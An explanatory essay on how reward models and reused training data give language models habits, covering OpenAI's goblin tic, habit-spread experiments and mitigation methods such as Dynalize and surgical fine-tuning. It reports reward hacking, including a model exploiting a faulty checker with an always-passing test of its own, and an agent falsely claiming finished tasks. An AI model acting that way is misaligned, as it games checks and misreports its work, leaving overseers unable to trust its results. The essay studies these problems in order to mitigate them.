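A year later, OpenAI traced another habit to one reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation.

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked that the check include both words. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming, and OpenAI found the first clue to the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

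ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. The personality called Nerdy asked for a playful and wise mentor who would avoid taking weighty subjects too seriously. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response in other settings:

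(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that if the models had simply picked up an internet trend, mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly. Their concentration could still have had several causes. The Nerdy instructions might have encouraged such metaphors without any special training, and people who chose the setting may have asked different kinds of questions.

OpenAI then looked at the rewards. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

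The 76.2% figure counts datasets, not individual answers with goblins. In a hypothetical audit of 21 datasets, outputs with creatures might have the higher average score in 16, which is 76.2%. The difference could be large or tiny in each of the 16, and many individual outputs with goblins could still score below outputs without them.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences between tasks. But the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI does not report the stricter test of replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word, leaving the rest of the output unchanged and scoring it again.

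### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs that the model wrote under the Nerdy prompt, so it could not directly explain goblins in other settings. OpenAI tracked during training how often the model mentioned creatures with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In an invented example, they might triple from 20 to 60 per 1,000 responses with the prompt and from 0.3 to 0.9 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

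Reusing a model's outputs as training data can then strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain goblins.
2. The model writes goblins more often.
3. Developers select some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tuning makes the words in those examples more likely, including "goblin".

By the last step the habit no longer depends on the original reward, and it can pass to a later model that learns from the same examples. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This increase is consistent with the loop, but OpenAI did not report training a comparison model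 without the goblin and gremlin examples.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the spread in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", with the same system prompt before every example, then tested the models with other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. When they trained with some more distinctive prompts, the habit appeared mostly under the training prompt.

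The researchers could partly predict, before training, how much a habit would spread. They compared each model's internal representations under a given system prompt with those under its default prompt, which has no added system message. A habit learned under the given prompt spread less when the two sets of representations were further apart. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B across four behaviours, including sycophancy and concise reasoning.

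By this account, a habit learned under a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should appear mostly under that prompt. OpenAI's figures partly support this, since goblins remained far more common in Nerdy responses even as they increased elsewhere. Earlier training may also have helped the habit spread. In one experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then trained the same habit under other prompts. The gap between the rate under the training prompt and the rate under other prompts fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8. However, their models learned from examples, unlike OpenAI's, which initially learned from a reward.

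To confine a habit to its training prompt, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

loss = ordinary training loss + D( P₀ ‖ P )

P₀ is the original model's distribution of answers under the default prompt, P is the corresponding distribution for the model being trained, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty grows when training changes the model's default answers, but it doesn't stop the model from learning the habit under the training prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

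| Model and training | Same prompt as in training | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

They did not report accuracy for the goblin models, but they did for a separate experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning. The model could exploit a faulty checker by supplying its own test that always passed. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 38.0% to 45.4%, but in 49.8% of its responses the model gave a wrong solution and used the exploit. With a version of the penalty, accuracy was 44.2% and the exploit appeared in 0.2% of responses.

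A standard penalty, which discourages any departure from the original model under the training prompt, also eliminated the exploit, but accuracy was only 40.7%. The standard deviations of the trained models' accuracies ranged from 1.8 to 6.3 points, so the new penalty's advantage over the standard one is uncertain.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI made four separate changes, which act at different points.

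| Repair | What it changes | Reported effect on goblins |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The settings that users can choose | Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Later reinforcement learning | No separate figure |
| Filtering creature words from training data | Later training on examples | No separate figure |
| Adding an instruction to Codex | The prompt for GPT-5.5 | No separate figure |

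Retiring the personality in March 2026 took effect at once because it removed the prompt under which most goblins appeared. It did not change the model's weights. Removing the reward and filtering the data address the cause, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found it. So when employees noticed the goblins in Codex, the company added an instruction for that model.

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other animals or creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Without that exception, Codex might have trouble helping someone program a fantasy game. A data filter that deletes every example with a creature in it carries a similar risk, because some mentions of creatures, such as frogs, are legitimate.

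OpenAI's post gives no accuracy results for these repairs, so their side effects are unknown. It also does not show how much each repair would have achieved alone. In TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes*, a user lists phrases from a long conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." A single conversation can show that the habit survived, but not whether it had become rarer.

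### Dynalize

OpenAI identified the reward behind the goblins only after several models with the habit had reached users. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for such patterns during training. Its method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model and adds a list of penalties that changes as the model being trained develops new habits.

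Every five training steps, a large model called GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent answers, each with its reward score and a label showing whether it scored above the average for its prompt. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers, since the reward model already discourages whatever the low-scoring ones have in common. It describes each flaw precisely enough for another model to recognize it in a single answer. One description, for example, covers answers that ask two or more distinct questions.

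The program considers a proposed penalty only if GLM 5.2 found the flaw in answers to at least two prompts. Another check discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties, and the program adds at most one new penalty to the list each time. It removes a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more. Training continues while GLM 5.2 works on proposals.

A smaller and faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer against the whole list. The reward for an answer then becomes

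training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a counselling reply that opens with "Okay, so" and asks three questions, and 1.4 to a plainer reply. If the list includes both flaws, the first reply loses a full point and drops to 1.0. The training algorithm compares each answer with the average for its prompt. With only these two replies, the first goes from 0.3 above the average to 0.2 below it, so training now makes it less likely.

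This comparison means that a penalty can come too late. If every reply to a prompt opened with "Okay", each would lose the same 0.5 and the differences between them would not change. The penalty can discourage the opening only while the model still starts some replies another way.

### What spread without penalties

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on each of two tasks, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. Each run lasted 200 steps, and each step used 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. In the counselling task, the model wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgments. In the writing task, the model wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories.

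With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that started with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew the same way until a penalty explicitly covered this opening. In the writing task, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt asked for.

The habits also appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. All the story prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of reasoning passages that named the forum rose from 1% to 59% in training with the reward model alone. When a final answer scored well, training made the whole output more likely, including the reasoning.

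Dynalize found 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. They covered wording, such as heavy use of dashes, and content, such as plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. Without penalties, over 90% of the final model's counselling replies had at least one of the 20 flaws, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. Common flaws usually persisted at a low rate, while some rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

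In one example, a patient said that irritation had "kinda" taken over before they could pause. The model trained without penalties combined several flaws in one reply. It opened with "Okay", recapped the patient's week, listed three things to try at a family brunch and ended with a question. The Dynalize model briefly asked what the patient had done, said or felt as the irritation built up.

### Lower reward, better results

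The researchers used two benchmarks to measure quality independently of the reward model. MindEval simulates conversations with 50 patients and rates each conversation from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates 96 stories on a 100-point scale. In the table, "late average" covers checkpoints from steps 150 to 200, and the last column gives the reward model's score over the same period.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Late average | Reward model's score |
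|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The reward model's scores in the table exclude the penalties, so the lower scores with Dynalize are not simply the result of subtracting them. The reason is probably that the scores depend partly on real quality and partly on features such as stock openings. To illustrate with an invented split, the counselling total of 1.00 without penalties might be 0.60 for quality and 0.40 for such features, while the Dynalize total of 0.92 might be 0.75 and 0.17. The answers would then have improved even though their reward fell. The reward model outputs only the total, so its scores alone can't show whether this happened.

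Part of Dynalize's advantage comes from avoiding the decline late in training. A model trained with the reward model alone and stopped at its best checkpoint would have scored 3.69 for counselling, only 0.15 below the late average with Dynalize. But finding that checkpoint would require a benchmark that measures quality better than the reward model does.

The improvement in counselling was also uneven. MindEval averages five criteria, and about half of the gain came from the one that rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. The late average for this criterion was 3.66 with Dynalize and 2.52 with the reward model alone. For clinical accuracy and competence, the averages were 3.73 and 3.54. The benchmarks do not cover mathematics or general knowledge, so they cannot rule out side effects there.

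All these ratings come from language models. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the results on both benchmarks, so training a model to avoid outputs that GLM 5.2 rates poorly could raise its scores even if people saw no improvement. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same counselling conversations. They put the late advantage of Dynalize at 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with GLM 5.2's estimate of 0.45.

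The agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on one judge's particular biases, but different models can share biases. The study reports no ratings of the trained models by patients or psychologists, and it did not repeat the check on stories. The counselling results come from one training run per method.

### Fixing the reward model instead

The penalties identify the reward model's mistakes, so a developer might prefer to correct the reward model once and train normally. Baldo and colleagues tested this for counselling. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply scored well and triggered no penalties, while the rejected reply triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model.

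Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. When the researchers trained a counselling model with it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Dynalize found mostly different flaws this time, much as would be expected from reward bias substitution.

Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each new reply with the earlier ones in its input. It could therefore have given repeated openings lower scores, but MindEval scores still declined without penalties. Dynalize kept MindEval scores high in this setting too. Its main drawback is that a second model has to check every answer during training.

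### A penalty on reflection words

A habit can also grow when the reward comes mainly from automatic checks. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming model from the software company JetBrains. Its Thinking version reasons at length before answering, while its Instruct version is meant to answer directly. During an early reinforcement learning run, the Instruct version began to fill its answers with reasoning such as "Wait, perhaps I missed a case."

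To stop this, the developers reduced the reward for correct answers that contained reflection words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The reduction had three levels, depending on how many of these words appeared. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a correct answer with a reward of 1 might keep 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. They excluded tasks where these words could belong in the output.

Near the end of training, the average response to a mathematics problem contained 7.3 reflection words without the penalty and 0.6 with it, a 92% reduction. The count per 1,000 characters fell by only 72%, from 0.75 to 0.21, which suggests that the responses also became much shorter. The model may have switched to wording that was not on the list.

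The penalty's effect on accuracy is unclear because Kojic and colleagues do not compare accuracy with and without it. On problems from a mathematics contest for high-school students, the Instruct version scored 29.9% before reinforcement learning and 41.7% afterwards, but this change reflects the training as a whole. The Thinking version, which was free to reflect, scored 58.4% on the same problems. It also had different training, so the gap does not measure the penalty's effect, but it is a reason to check whether the penalty lowers accuracy.

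### Surgical fine-tuning

Developers who start from a finished model often cannot change the reward used to train it. NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 sometimes repeats a failed step when it works as an agent. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, tried to correct this behaviour with a very small update.

The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on 1,590 successful attempts by a stronger model at programming tasks. The loss trained the model to imitate the stronger model's actions, such as its tool calls, but not the reasoning between them. A separate penalty discouraged drift in the model's own reasoning.

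A small update can disappear when developers merge it into a model's weights, because computers store the weights with limited precision. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If training changes a weight from 1 to 1.001, it is rounded back to 1, while 1.005 is rounded up to 1.0078. By one measure of size, merging in this format erased about two thirds of the update. Sandha and colleagues therefore rounded the weights at every training step, so that they always computed the loss on the model they would release.

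The table compares the original 16-bit model with two adapters trained on the same data. The first row gives the average score on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on the command line. The second gives the share of attempts at 58 of those tasks in which a judge model found a repeated step.

| Measure | Original | Ordinary adapter | Adapter trained with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
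| Terminal-Bench score | 63.3% | 63.5% | 69.1% |
| Attempts with a repeated step | 45.4% | 37.6% | 36.8% |

The update reduced the habit by about a fifth. The ordinary adapter reduced it almost as much without improving the score, so fewer repeated steps alone cannot explain the higher score. The model with the higher score also falsely claimed to have finished a task less often.

The capability checks showed little damage. The 16-bit model lost at most 0.4 points on any of six tests covering science, programming, following instructions, long documents and images. A more compressed version lost at most 0.8 points on any of the same tests, but 3.1 points in the research category of a separate benchmark. The researchers did not report how often the compressed version repeated steps.
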